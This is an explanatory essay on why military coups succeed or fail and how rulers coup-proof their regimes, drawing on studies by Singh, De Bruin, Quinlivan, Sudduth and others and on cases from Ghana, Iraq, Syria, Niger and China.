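According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the committee was a group of feeble old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting it in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment.

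The battle account would predict a win for the committee, which had far more force. So would any simple rule about rank, because the top of the armed forces supported the coup. The vote account fits the outcome better, since many Russians and some officers preferred Yeltsin. The case is therefore good evidence that expectations can outweigh firepower, but weaker evidence that political opinions don't matter.

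In Spain, one man had enough authority to tell the whole army which side it would take, and he opposed the coup, but nobody in Moscow had that authority. The plotters were the officers' formal superiors, so commanders had to judge from the plotters' behaviour whether other units would obey them, and the plotters seemed to doubt it too.

### Success by rank

If the outcome of a coup depends on which side soldiers expect to win, senior officers should succeed more often than junior ones, because they can more easily make a coup look settled. Generals can call meetings, issue orders through normal channels and speak on the army's behalf. A captain who announces a coup from a captured radio station gives listeners little evidence that the rest of the army supports him.

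Singh divides coups into those from the top of the military, usually led by generals; those from the middle, led by majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels; and those from the bottom, led by captains, more junior officers or enlisted soldiers. Of the 471 attempts he studied, 238 (51%) succeeded, and coups from the top succeeded most often.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a large gap using a different classification. They sorted 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. Coups led by defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services or members of ruling juntas counted as coups by *elite officers*, or "from above", and all others as coups by *combat officers*, or "from below".

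| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers (from above) | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Combat officers (from below) | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

A plotter's position in the regime often doesn't match his military rank. Egypt's 1952 coup, led by Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, counts as a coup from below even though a general, Muhammad Naguib, took part. Nasser was still a colonel in 1954, but he sat on the ruling junta, so his move against Naguib that year counts as a coup from above. By another dataset's coding, 49 of the coups from below had a general among the plotters, and 40 of those from above had no general.

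Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review that shares its title with Singh's book, points out that the gap by rank may exist because higher rank brings more hard power, which would support the battle account. But Singh describes the middle ranks as running the fighting units, so if firepower were decisive, colonels should do at least as well as generals. A general has more firepower only if the colonels obey him, and during a coup it is uncertain whether they will.

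### Why about half of attempts succeed

*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that the overall success rate of coups is a poor measure of how strong governments are, because plotters choose when to act. They wait until their chances are just good enough to justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects the lowest odds plotters will accept.

The no-coup condition implies that an officer who would gain w by staying loyal, gain V from a successful coup and lose F from a failed one acts once his chance of success reaches (w + F)/(V + F). With w = 3, V = 10 and F = 4, this threshold is 7/14, or one half. If every plotter had these payoffs and acted as soon as the odds allowed, half of all attempts would succeed in every country. A stronger government would face fewer attempts, because its opponents would rarely reach even odds, but it would defeat the same share of them.

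This could also produce a gap between ranks. Suppose a chief of staff values his present position at 6 and a captain values his at 1. With the same V and F, the chief of staff waits until the chance of success is 10/14, or 71%, while the captain acts at 5/14, or 36%. These figures are invented, but the gap is not much smaller than the one Albrecht and colleagues found. So generals may succeed more often partly because they have more to lose and are choosier about when to act. Capozza's own model also allows plotters to differ in influence, which comes from arms, command and closeness to power. Adding people who have none of these achieves nothing.

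Capozza also argues that fear of a purge pushes undecided officers to take sides early. If victorious plotters would impose a penalty of 20 on loyalists instead of 10, the commander in the example joins if p exceeds 1/3. This lowers the threshold more than tripling his reward did. But in Capozza's model a reputation for brutality helps plotters only up to a point, because officers will not help install a junta that they expect to turn on them next.

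Sources disagree on whether the success rate of coup attempts has stayed near one half. Baker and colleagues found that it remained fairly stable from 1950 to 2021, even as attempts became somewhat less common. The Powell–Thyne totals imply about 18 successes in 34 attempts from 2011 to roughly 2024. But the Pew Research Center (2017) reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had succeeded, compared with well over half between 1946 and 1969. If each attempt had a 50% probability of success, six or fewer successes out of 24 would occur only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for Pew's figure.

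Some of the disagreement comes from using different lists of coup attempts. The Center for Systemic Peace, whose figures Pew used, records more failures than Powell and Thyne do. Up to 2017, it counts 210 successes in 530 attempts (40%), while they count 235 in 475 (49%). Capozza's argument explains why the rate might be stable, but it doesn't require a rate of exactly one half. The rate would change if plotters became more reckless or governments punished failure more harshly.

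### Objections to the coordination account

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the case that critics raise most often. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that the plotters entered the state broadcaster, the private channel CNN Türk and a major newspaper, yet still lost. Singh replies that their message was poor and came too late to silence the other side. A newsreader read a statement from plotters who did not give their names, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country on CNN Türk before soldiers shut it down. Orbach adds that crowds helped defeat the coup, and concludes that Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is dated because no one can silence every channel in a modern country.

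The reply is reasonable for Turkey, but it risks making the theory fit any outcome, since a win by plotters who control the airwaves can be credited to the broadcast and a loss can be blamed on a bad message. Singh explains Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela the same way, as a popular attempt undermined by a garbled message. To test the theory properly, someone would have to judge the quality of the message without knowing who won.

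Rabinowitz finds a similar problem in Ghana. Singh argues that junior officers nearly succeeded there in 1967 because their control of information created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior commanders from resisting. By his own account, though, the attempt ended when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters. To Rabinowitz, this suggests that loyalty mattered more than coordination. She also suggests that plotters may be able to make a convincing case only if soldiers already doubt the government's legitimacy.

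Apart from rank, Singh's main statistical evidence is that the outcomes of a country's past coups help predict the outcome of the next one. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) offers a model of why this might happen. If a regime has survived an attempt, every officer knows it is fairly strong and knows the others know it too. Officers may then stay loyal however dissatisfied they become, because nobody expects anyone else to rebel. Rabinowitz is unconvinced, since officers could easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and follow a new leader they respect.

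Orbach's strongest objection concerns ideology. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several leading politicians and generals. At first they had sympathisers in the high command. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the rising. Most officers regarded him as divine, so open support for the rebels became impossible. In Germany in 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. Once it was clear that he had survived the assassination attempt, claims that the whole army had joined the coup no longer sounded credible.

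A defender of Singh can argue that ideology worked through expectations in both cases. Even a Japanese officer who privately doubted the emperor's divinity would have expected everyone else to obey the emperor. This argument supports treating coups as coordination games, but it doesn't support Singh's stronger claim that ideology doesn't matter, because shared beliefs determine which announcements other officers will find convincing. Juan Carlos could stop a coup with a short speech largely because of what Spanish officers already believed about their king.

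The evidence also comes from a narrow set of places. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are Ghanaian, and his statistics begin in 1950, so they exclude earlier coups in Europe, China and Japan. Anderson (2016) argues in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a long democratic tradition. However, Albrecht and colleagues found that success rates are remarkably similar across regions.

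Baker and colleagues had no direct measure of how many people joined each coup, so they used the Cline Center's labels as a rough substitute, treating popular coups as large and conspiracies as small. In the country-years with a popular coup, 71 of 82 attempts succeeded. None of the 198 conspiracies did, but that may be true by definition, since the Cline Center treats conspiracies as a separate category from realised and attempted coups. The success rate for popular coups is also hard to interpret, because people flock to a coup that already seems to be winning. Separating cause from effect would require knowing what commanders expected hour by hour, before they knew the result. Singh's interviews, recorded long after the events, are about the closest evidence available.

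## Dividing the armed forces against each other

Most commanders try to join the side they expect to win, so a ruler benefits greatly from a force in the capital that will fight for him whatever the army does. *Counterbalancing* means building such a force outside the regular military's command. The force can be a presidential guard, a militarised police force, a party militia or a contingent of foreign troops. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that it must report to the government outside the military chain of command and have access to the places plotters would try to seize. A loyal paratroop regiment under the army's chief of staff doesn't qualify, because the chief of staff could order it to join a coup.

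### Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Coups then became rare in some of the countries that had suffered most from them. Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, tried to explain how they and the Saudi royal family had protected themselves from coups. The methods he listed include rival security agencies, the use of relatives and fellow tribesmen in key posts, and the one most relevant here, the *parallel military*.

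A parallel military must be able to fight any disloyal troops near the palace and the ministries, but it doesn't have to be able to defeat the whole army. It needs the same heavy weapons as the army, or officers considering a coup will disregard it. The three countries divided their ground forces in quite different proportions in 1998.

| Country | Regular ground forces | Parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
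| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades and a guard regiment | National Guard: 8 brigades |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | Republican Guard: 6 divisions; Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades; special forces: 2 brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division; special forces: 1 division |

Where forces are stationed matters as much as their size. The Saudis stationed the regular army in military cities near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between it and the capital. The Guard recruits from the tribes that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929.

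Quinlivan also expected a parallel military to make plots harder to keep secret. Well-trained officers who expect to fight it will want several times its strength, so they have to recruit more units. Suppose each unit they approach has a 5% chance of exposing them. With three units, the plot stays secret 86% of the time, but with fifteen, only 46% of the time. This led Quinlivan to conclude that professional training makes officers less likely to attempt a coup.

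A guard that grows large enough to be useful in war becomes harder to trust. Iraq's Republican Guard was little more than one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. By the end of the decade, Saddam had expanded it to 28 brigades because he needed troops who could attack. His home town of Tikrit could no longer supply enough men. Quinlivan calculated that a division of 10,000 would take every man aged 20 to 39 from a community of more than 70,000. The Guard therefore recruited widely and chose people for competence. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed the Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the Republican Guard.

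Asad had the same problem within his own family, and he survived it because he had more than one parallel force. His brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which by the early 1980s had four brigades and were the largest force in Damascus. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him. He brought other units close to the capital to support the Republican Guard, and for about a month in early 1984 the two sides faced each other in the city. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly ordered their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother and went into exile, and Asad cut the Defense Companies down to a regular army division.

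### Fewer successful coups

Quinlivan picked three regimes that had survived, so he couldn't tell whether parallel forces had saved them. Other rulers might have built the same forces and fallen anyway. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but leaves the underlying risk of a coup high. Two of Quinlivan's three regimes have since fallen, neither to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels overthrew Asad's son in 2024.

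*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) and the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) examine rulers who fell as well as rulers who survived. De Bruin used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to record who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years, and where each force was based (De Bruin 2021). This let her separate forces that could oppose the army in a coup from those that only appeared able to. She also studied sixteen coup attempts in detail, of which twelve failed and four succeeded.

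She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Military strength was only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or coup success, so it is unlikely to explain this result.

Counterbalancing could prevent coups in two ways. It could make a plot harder to agree on, because the heads of separate forces rarely meet, or it could give some soldiers their own reasons to resist. De Bruin's case studies mostly support the second explanation. A new junta has good reason to disband the old ruler's guard, since he might use it to retake power, so plotters can't convincingly promise to keep it. The guards resist because they expect to lose their jobs or privileges if the coup succeeds.

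In the previous section's example, an ordinary commander gained 2 by joining a successful coup, lost 10 by ending up on the losing side, and joined once he put the chance of success above 0.48. If the new rulers would disband a guard commander's unit even if he helped them, joining a successful coup might be worth −6 to him, and he would join only if he put the chance of success above about 0.73. When both commanders put the chance at 0.6, the ordinary commander joins the coup and the guard commander fights it. His resistance may then persuade commanders who are still waiting that the coup isn't certain to win.

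Presidential guards also help protect the leader from capture. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Austin Matthews examined 387 coup attempts and estimated that plotters succeed about 84% of the time when they capture the leader, compared with 25% when they don't. They capture him in about 56% of attempts if he has no separate presidential guard, and in 28% if he has one. Even when generals lead the coup, a guard lowers the chance of capture from 69% to 39%.

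Combining these figures suggests that a guard lowers a coup attempt's chance of success from roughly 58% (0.56 × 0.84 + 0.44 × 0.25) to about 42% (0.28 × 0.84 + 0.72 × 0.25). This probably overstates the effect, because plotters who are already winning find it easier to capture a president.

South Vietnam and Bangladesh show the difference a presidential guard can make. In November 1960 rebel officers surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in Saigon, but his guard held them off until loyal divisions arrived. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a 30,000-strong militia to counterbalance the army but no presidential guard. In August 1975 rebel soldiers besieged the militia in its stations, broke into his house and killed him.

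### The same number of attempts, or more

De Bruin found no sign that counterbalancing also discourages officers from attempting coups, though Quinlivan's argument about secrecy and risk implies that it should. Rulers with counterweights faced as many attempts as other rulers, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

This finding fits an extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, in which coup-proofing did not predict coup attempts. They did not study whether attempts succeed, so their result does not contradict De Bruin's main claim. In a comment on her book, Gutmann writes that his research left him "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and that he would like to see whether her result on coup success holds up under other measures of counterbalancing. His request is fair because researchers have to decide which of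 a country's many armed bodies count as counterweights.

Averages may also hide differences between types of coup and types of force. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite officers or lower-ranking ones are likely to attempt it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin found that new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt the next year, but that new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant link to it.

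It is unclear whether new forces cause the extra attempts. A ruler may create a guard in response to rumours of a plot, and the plot may go ahead anyway. De Bruin admits that she can't rule this out. Some rulers who counterbalance might also face more coups whatever forces they built. Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020) find that, among autocrats, counterbalancing is most common under personalist dictators, who have weak institutions and narrow support.

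In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces when doing so can provoke the army. He suspected that they choose their timing, so he compared how much dictators increased counterbalancing after a failed coup with what happened over the same period in dictatorships that hadn't had one. Failed coups led to a moderate increase in counterbalancing. One likely reason is that the boldest plotters are by then dead, in prison or abroad, and the remaining officers are anxious to look loyal. This timing makes it a little harder to tell whether new forces provoke coups. One coup makes another more likely (the "coup trap"), so some of the attempts that follow a new force may be after-effects of the earlier coup.

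Sierra Leone is one of Kyzym's two examples, along with Turkey. After part of the army tried to overthrow Siaka Stevens in 1971, he brought in troops from neighbouring Guinea to protect him and then built up a paramilitary police force. He stayed in power until he retired in 1985. Kyzym's finding is about when dictators build counterweights, which isn't quite the same as when they can do so safely, but Stevens did at least have foreign protection before he built his.

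### Ghana, 1960 to 1966

Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, tried to build counterweights while his army was still intact and able to stop him. He expanded the President's Own Guard Regiment and gave it better weapons than the army had. In the months before the coup that overthrew him, he also sought parliament's approval for a new popular militia. The militia was officially meant to help end white minority rule in Rhodesia, but it would also have counterbalanced the army. Rumours spread that he was about to enlarge the guard again. According to De Bruin, officers feared that he planned to abolish the army.

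In February 1966, while Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, was on his way to Vietnam and the chief of defence staff was in Addis Ababa, Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka moved troops from Kumasi to the capital, Accra. The guard regiment fought at Nkrumah's residence but surrendered the same day. Police Commissioner John Harlley, one of the coup's leaders, then complained on behalf of the plotters about a "private army" that cost more than half a million pounds a year and a secret plan to replace the national army with a militia of "fanatics".

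Harlley had good reason to make the plan sound worse than it was, and Ghana's plotters had other complaints, including the state of the economy. Still, a counterweight that could help defeat coups once it is finished gives officers a strong reason to act before then. The officer in the earlier example gains 10 from a successful coup and loses 4 from a failed one. Today he has an even chance of success, so a coup is worth 3 to him. Once the militia is ready, his chance will fall to 0.3 and a coup will be worth only 0.2. If he also thinks the president will abolish the army, staying loyal is worth nothing to him, and his best choice is to act before the militia is ready.

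De Bruin compares Nkrumah with three other rulers who built new forces in the same period. Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keïta of Mali created a popular militia, and his army overthrew him in 1968. Officers may find police less threatening than a militia because police have an obvious job of their own. Four cases are too few to settle this, particularly since Castro's army had just come out of his own revolution.

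### When the two sides fight

Counterbalancing works because armed counterweights resist coups, but that resistance can also lead to civil war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom escalate this far, but are more likely to where an armed counterweight exists. Among other cases, she compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and another in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

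Sudan is a more recent and much bloodier example. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the Darfur militias, partly as protection against his own army. Its commander helped the generals remove Bashir in 2019 and seize full power in 2021. In April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war over control of the country.

Counterweights can also leave a country vulnerable to rebellion. Powell (2017) argues that they do the most harm when a ruler is afraid to send his protectors away from the capital. His best troops then guard the palace while an insurgency grows in the provinces.

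### Whose guards are they?

Niger's presidential guard saved President Bazoum from a coup attempt in March 2021, overthrew him in July 2023, and later saved the man who replaced him. Its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, was a loyalist of Bazoum's predecessor, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership. The day after Tchiani's men detained Bazoum, the army command declared its support for them, saying it wanted to avoid fighting between the forces.

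De Bruin's argument helps explain why the guard changed sides. Guards resist a coup if they expect to do worse under the new rulers, so they stay loyal only while the present ruler treats them better than a successor would. Bazoum was reportedly about to retire Tchiani, and ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) quotes the Sahel specialist Alex Thurston as writing that Tchiani "was not the only one who saw his job under threat". The day after the coup, Liberia's military chief of staff, Prince C. Johnson III, urged governments in the region to limit the power of presidential guards.

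Matthews excluded coup attempts that the guards themselves helped plan. That makes sense for measuring how well guards protect a leader from other soldiers, but it means his figures cover only loyal guards. A ruler deciding whether to create a guard unit also has to consider the chance that it will arrest him.

Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, see a wider pattern of special forces turning on governments that had favoured them. Special forces led the successful coup in Guinea in 2021 and the failed one in Benin in December 2025. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes argue that such units get the best training and equipment, do the hardest fighting, and come to think of themselves as the state's real protectors. Most of these units belong to the regular army, so they aren't counterweights in De Bruin's sense. The argument also rests on countries where elite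 units rebelled, though many governments have elite units that never do.

On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers mutinied against Tchiani. Some seized hostages at Base 101, the air base at Niamey's airport, and others tried to enter the presidential palace. The presidential guard pushed them back from the palace, according to a security source cited in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (Ehigiator, 2026). This time the guard had good reason to defend the ruler, because he was its former commander and the mutineers came from the frontline units that his junta had disappointed.

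The guard couldn't easily win alone. The mutineers outnumbered it and held the air base for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight against them on the ground and from the air. The Africa Corps is a state-controlled military force with an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in Niger. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) quotes the Russian ambassador as saying the mutineers were "neutralized particularly thanks to the intervention" of the Russians. The ambassador had an interest in crediting Russia, but several analysts and a diplomat gave similar accounts.

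Foreign protectors have some advantages for a ruler. They have no friends among the mutineers, and their commander can't realistically make himself president. They also stand to lose their position if a new government sends them home, so they have the same reason to resist a coup as a presidential guard does. In Niamey, the Africa Corps had a more immediate reason, because the mutineers had seized the airport where it has its headquarters. But foreign protectors take their orders from another government. The roughly 1,500 French troops in Niger did not free Bazoum when Tchiani detained him in 2023.

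## Choosing, paying and purging officers for loyalty

A guard force is only as reliable as its officers, as President Bazoum found when his own guard detained him. Rulers who fear a coup therefore also control which officers get commands, how long they keep them and what they earn. Each method can make officers less willing or less able to attempt a coup, but it can also provoke one.

### Recruiting from one group

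*Ethnic stacking* means filling the officer corps with members of the ruler's own ethnic group, often starting with his relatives. An officer who owes his post to kinship with the ruler would probably lose it under anyone else, so he has little reason to rebel. Officers from other groups may want to rebel, but they no longer command the units they would need. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, for more than thirty years, until rebels rather than his own officers overthrew him in 1997. By the end of his rule, men from his home region of Équateur made up almost 80% of his officers, according to a political scientist quoted in ADF Magazine's *Ethnic stacking fuels coups* (2020).

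The changeover is the dangerous period because officers from other groups can see their careers ending but still command troops. In *Statistical Tests*, a chapter of her book on African armies, Harkness (2018) found that countries whose rulers built ethnic armies out of diverse officer corps had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. Rulers who already faced plots may have been the quickest to build ethnic armies, which would inflate that figure. Harkness also found that dismantling ethnic armies destabilised governments during later moves to democracy, presumably because the favoured officers now had careers to lose.

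In Sierra Leone, incomplete ethnic stacking of the army both provoked a coup attempt and helped to defeat it. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin recount in *The Rush To Personalize* how a coup led by John Bangura, an ethnic Temne, brought Siaka Stevens, an ethnic Limba, to office in 1968. Stevens began taking 80% of new recruits from northern groups, including the Limba and Temne, and pensioned off officers from the Mende, a southern group. In 1970 he turned on Temne officers as well. Bangura tried to overthrow him in March 1971, but Limba and Creole soldiers refused to follow. The army's third-in-command publicly denounced the coup, and other senior officers then arrested Bangura.

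Excluded groups can also start a war. Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that African rulers take that risk because, when several factions share control of the army, none can trust the others not to strike first. A coup can remove a ruler overnight, whereas rebels have to fight their way to the capital, so the ruler pushes his rivals out and accepts a higher risk of civil war. Laurent-Désiré Kabila, who replaced Mobutu with the help of Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi soldiers, ordered the Rwandans out in July 1998 because he feared a coup. Within days he faced a rebellion backed by Rwanda, and the war drew in more than half a dozen countries.

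Harkness links stacking to more coups, while Roessler thinks exclusion protects rulers from them. Both can be right if the risk of a coup rises while rulers are removing their rivals and falls once the rivals are gone. But rulers can't always remove them. According to the review *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler's later work found that governments and their challengers share power more often when both are strong, which makes rebellion less likely and coups more likely.

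### Rotation and pay

A commander who stays in one post for years learns which subordinates would follow him in a coup, and rotation separates him from those subordinates. In December 1973 Mao Zedong made eight of China's regional commanders swap posts and leave their staffs behind.

A transfer can also warn officers that they are being targeted. Algeria's ruler, Houari Boumédiène, reassigned or dismissed five members of his governing council on 10 December 1967, all from the faction led by the army chief, Colonel Tahar Zbiri. Four days later Zbiri sent tanks towards Algiers, where loyal gendarmes and air force units stopped them. It is hard to say how often this happens. Baturo and Olar point out that researchers tend to count reshuffles together with purges, although a transfer can be a reward, a punishment or neither.

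Higher pay makes loyalty more valuable to soldiers, but it doesn't directly make a coup harder. Stevens used money to do both. After Bangura's coup attempt, he distributed about 40,000 leones to the remaining loyal soldiers, who in return accepted foreign troops and their own disarmament.

The evidence on whether money prevents coups is mixed. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, found that dictators with larger military budgets were less likely to lose power in a coup, but budget size did not reliably predict coup attempts in tests by Gassebner and colleagues. Military budgets are also a poor measure of pay because they include equipment such as tanks, which may make a coup easier. Soldiers also come to count on the money. In December 1999 troops in Côte d'Ivoire mutinied over unpaid allowances from a peacekeeping mission, and within two days General Robert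 Guéï had taken power.

### When rulers can afford a purge

Purges are common in dictatorships. *Purging Militaries* lists 1,007 of them under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. A purge removes the officers most able to lead a coup, but other officers who might be next usually see it happen. Dismissed officers also keep their followers for a while. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, waited until his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, was abroad before dismissing him. The army ignored the replacement and took over the country within 17 hours.

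Sudduth uses a simple model to work out when a ruler can get away with it. Officers have a chance p₁ of staging a successful coup now and would have a chance p₂ later. A purge of severity c cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The prize is the same either way, so they put up with the purge as long as

p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁

Suppose the officers' chance is only 0.2 today but would recover to 0.5. The ruler can raise c to 1.5, which cuts their later chance to 0.2, and they still gain nothing by rebelling now. If their chance is already 0.5 and won't improve, even a mild purge gives them a reason to act at once. Rulers should therefore purge when officers are temporarily weak rather than when they fear a coup most.

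One such moment is just after a successful coup, when everyone has seen that much of the army supports the new ruler. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and recorded purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Dictators who had seized power in a coup purged most in their first years, while other dictators purged least in theirs. She excluded punishments of officers who had fought against the coup, so those punishments don't explain the pattern.

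Roessler had argued that new rulers exclude rivals because those rivals pose an unusually high threat. Sudduth's data suggest the opposite for dictators installed by a coup, who were less likely than other dictators to fall to another coup for about three years after taking power. This advantage fades quickly, so it doesn't rule out the coup trap.

Rulers sometimes misjudge when it is safe to purge. In 1998 President João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly led much of the army in a rebellion that ousted Vieira the following year. Bove and Rivera find that purges raise the risk of coups in autocracies, and Gassebner and colleagues found the same in a wider sample. If rulers mostly purge when officers are weak, a purge at a random time would be more dangerous than these results suggest, unless many of the purges were responses to plots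 already under way.

### Personal rule after failed coups

A failed coup gives a dictator a similar opportunity. It shows him who is disloyal and frightens insiders who stayed out of the plot, because they would have lost their own positions if it had succeeded. These insiders may accept changes that they would normally resist.

Timoneda and colleagues studied 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They scored each dictatorship from 0 to 1 on *personalism*, the extent to which the leader holds power rather than the group around him. Four of the eight indicators concern the security forces, such as whether the leader promotes officers for loyalty. In the two years after a failed coup, the predicted score rose from 0.366 to 0.497 (35.8%). The clearest increase was in the leader's control of the security forces, and it remained when they left purges out of the measure. Failed assassinations and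 new civil wars, which come from outside the regime, had no comparable effect.

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 with a council of twelve officers, and by 1974 he had given up most of his administrative duties. In 1975 some council members and several army officers tried to remove him. He cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977, and began moving men from his own tribe into sensitive army and security posts.

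The 35.8% figure probably overstates how much of the rise the coups caused. Timoneda and colleagues built artificial comparison cases for 23 leaders by blending dictatorships that had followed similar paths before the failed coup. A year after the coup, the real cases were only 0.06 points higher than the artificial ones, though this is still more than six times the normal yearly increase of 0.009. The result also counts against Thyne and Powell's earlier argument that failed coups can push rulers towards democracy, although a few rulers may still respond that way.

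### The cost in war

Coups and battles require many of the same skills, such as moving units quickly and coordinating with other commanders. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear coups therefore promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, centralise command and discourage them from talking to each other.

She compares Iraqi units during the Iran-Iraq War. In 1980 Saddam Hussein's army followed these rules and took about a month to capture the city of Khorramshahr from a smaller, poorly organised force. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam feared defeat more than he feared his generals. In the Republican Guard and some regular units, he promoted officers for competence, allowed large exercises and let commanders make more of their own decisions. In April 1988 these troops retook al-Faw in less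 than two days.

The comparison is useful because the country, the dictator and the enemy stayed the same, though by 1988 Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale. Neither fact easily explains why the improvement was concentrated in the units whose rules Saddam had changed.

In a 2011 study, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt looked for the same harm in interstate wars from 1967 to 1999. The side that had coup-proofed more than its opponent tended to lose more soldiers for each enemy soldier it killed. They measured coup-proofing by how far a state divided its forces into rival organisations, so their result is limited evidence about the effects of purges or ethnic stacking in particular. In *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict*, Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) suggest that purging senior officers can discourage later unrest, because it shows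 opponents that the regime can remove powerful people. Purges could deter rebels at home in this way without helping the army fight a foreign one.

### Which coups ruling parties deter

Unlike pay and purges, a ruling party gives ambitious insiders a way to restrain or replace the leader without using troops. Kim and Sudduth argue in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* that this matters only to plotters who want to keep the regime. They distinguish *reshuffling coups*, in which the ruling group replaces its leader, as Argentina's officers did in 1970, from *regime-change coups*, in which outsiders remove the whole group, as Gaddafi did to Libya's monarchy. Of 310 coup attempts against dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, 193 were regime-change coups and 117 were reshuffling coups.

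A party that supported the regime cut the yearly chance of a reshuffling coup attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%. Legislatures had a similar effect, and parties whose leadership could disagree with the dictator had a larger one. Kim and Sudduth found that these institutions had no significant effect on regime-change coups. For example, army officers who want to abolish a monarchy can't do it through the monarch's parliament, and watching others enjoy its privileges may make them angrier.

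They also call the effect on regime-change coups negligible, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They count an effect as meaningful only if it cuts the average risk by about 80%, so even a party that prevented a third of these coups would not count as having a meaningful effect.

### China's party army

China's People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and the party leader commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. In larger units a party committee makes the important decisions, and the commander and a *political commissar* of the same rank share responsibility for carrying them out. Political officers also manage promotions. A commander who wanted to march on Beijing would have to win over or get rid of his commissar, who reports to his own superiors.

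Imposing commissars on an existing professional army would take away its control over promotions and discipline, and losing that control has helped to provoke coups elsewhere. China's Communists avoided this problem because they built the army themselves during a revolution. Commissars offer less protection against plotters at the top. The Soviet army also had political officers, but its defence minister joined the coup of August 1991.

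Deng Xiaoping made the party more predictable in the 1980s. According to Kim and Sudduth, its top committee began meeting weekly and the Politburo, the wider leadership body, monthly, which made it harder for one man to accumulate power unnoticed. Xi Jinping has since concentrated power again and removed most members of the military commission that took office under him in 2022.

| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
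|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Lost his posts in 2023; a court later gave him a suspended death sentence |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of joint staff | The party expelled him in September 2026 |
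| Miao Hua | Head of political work | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline | Now vice-chairman |

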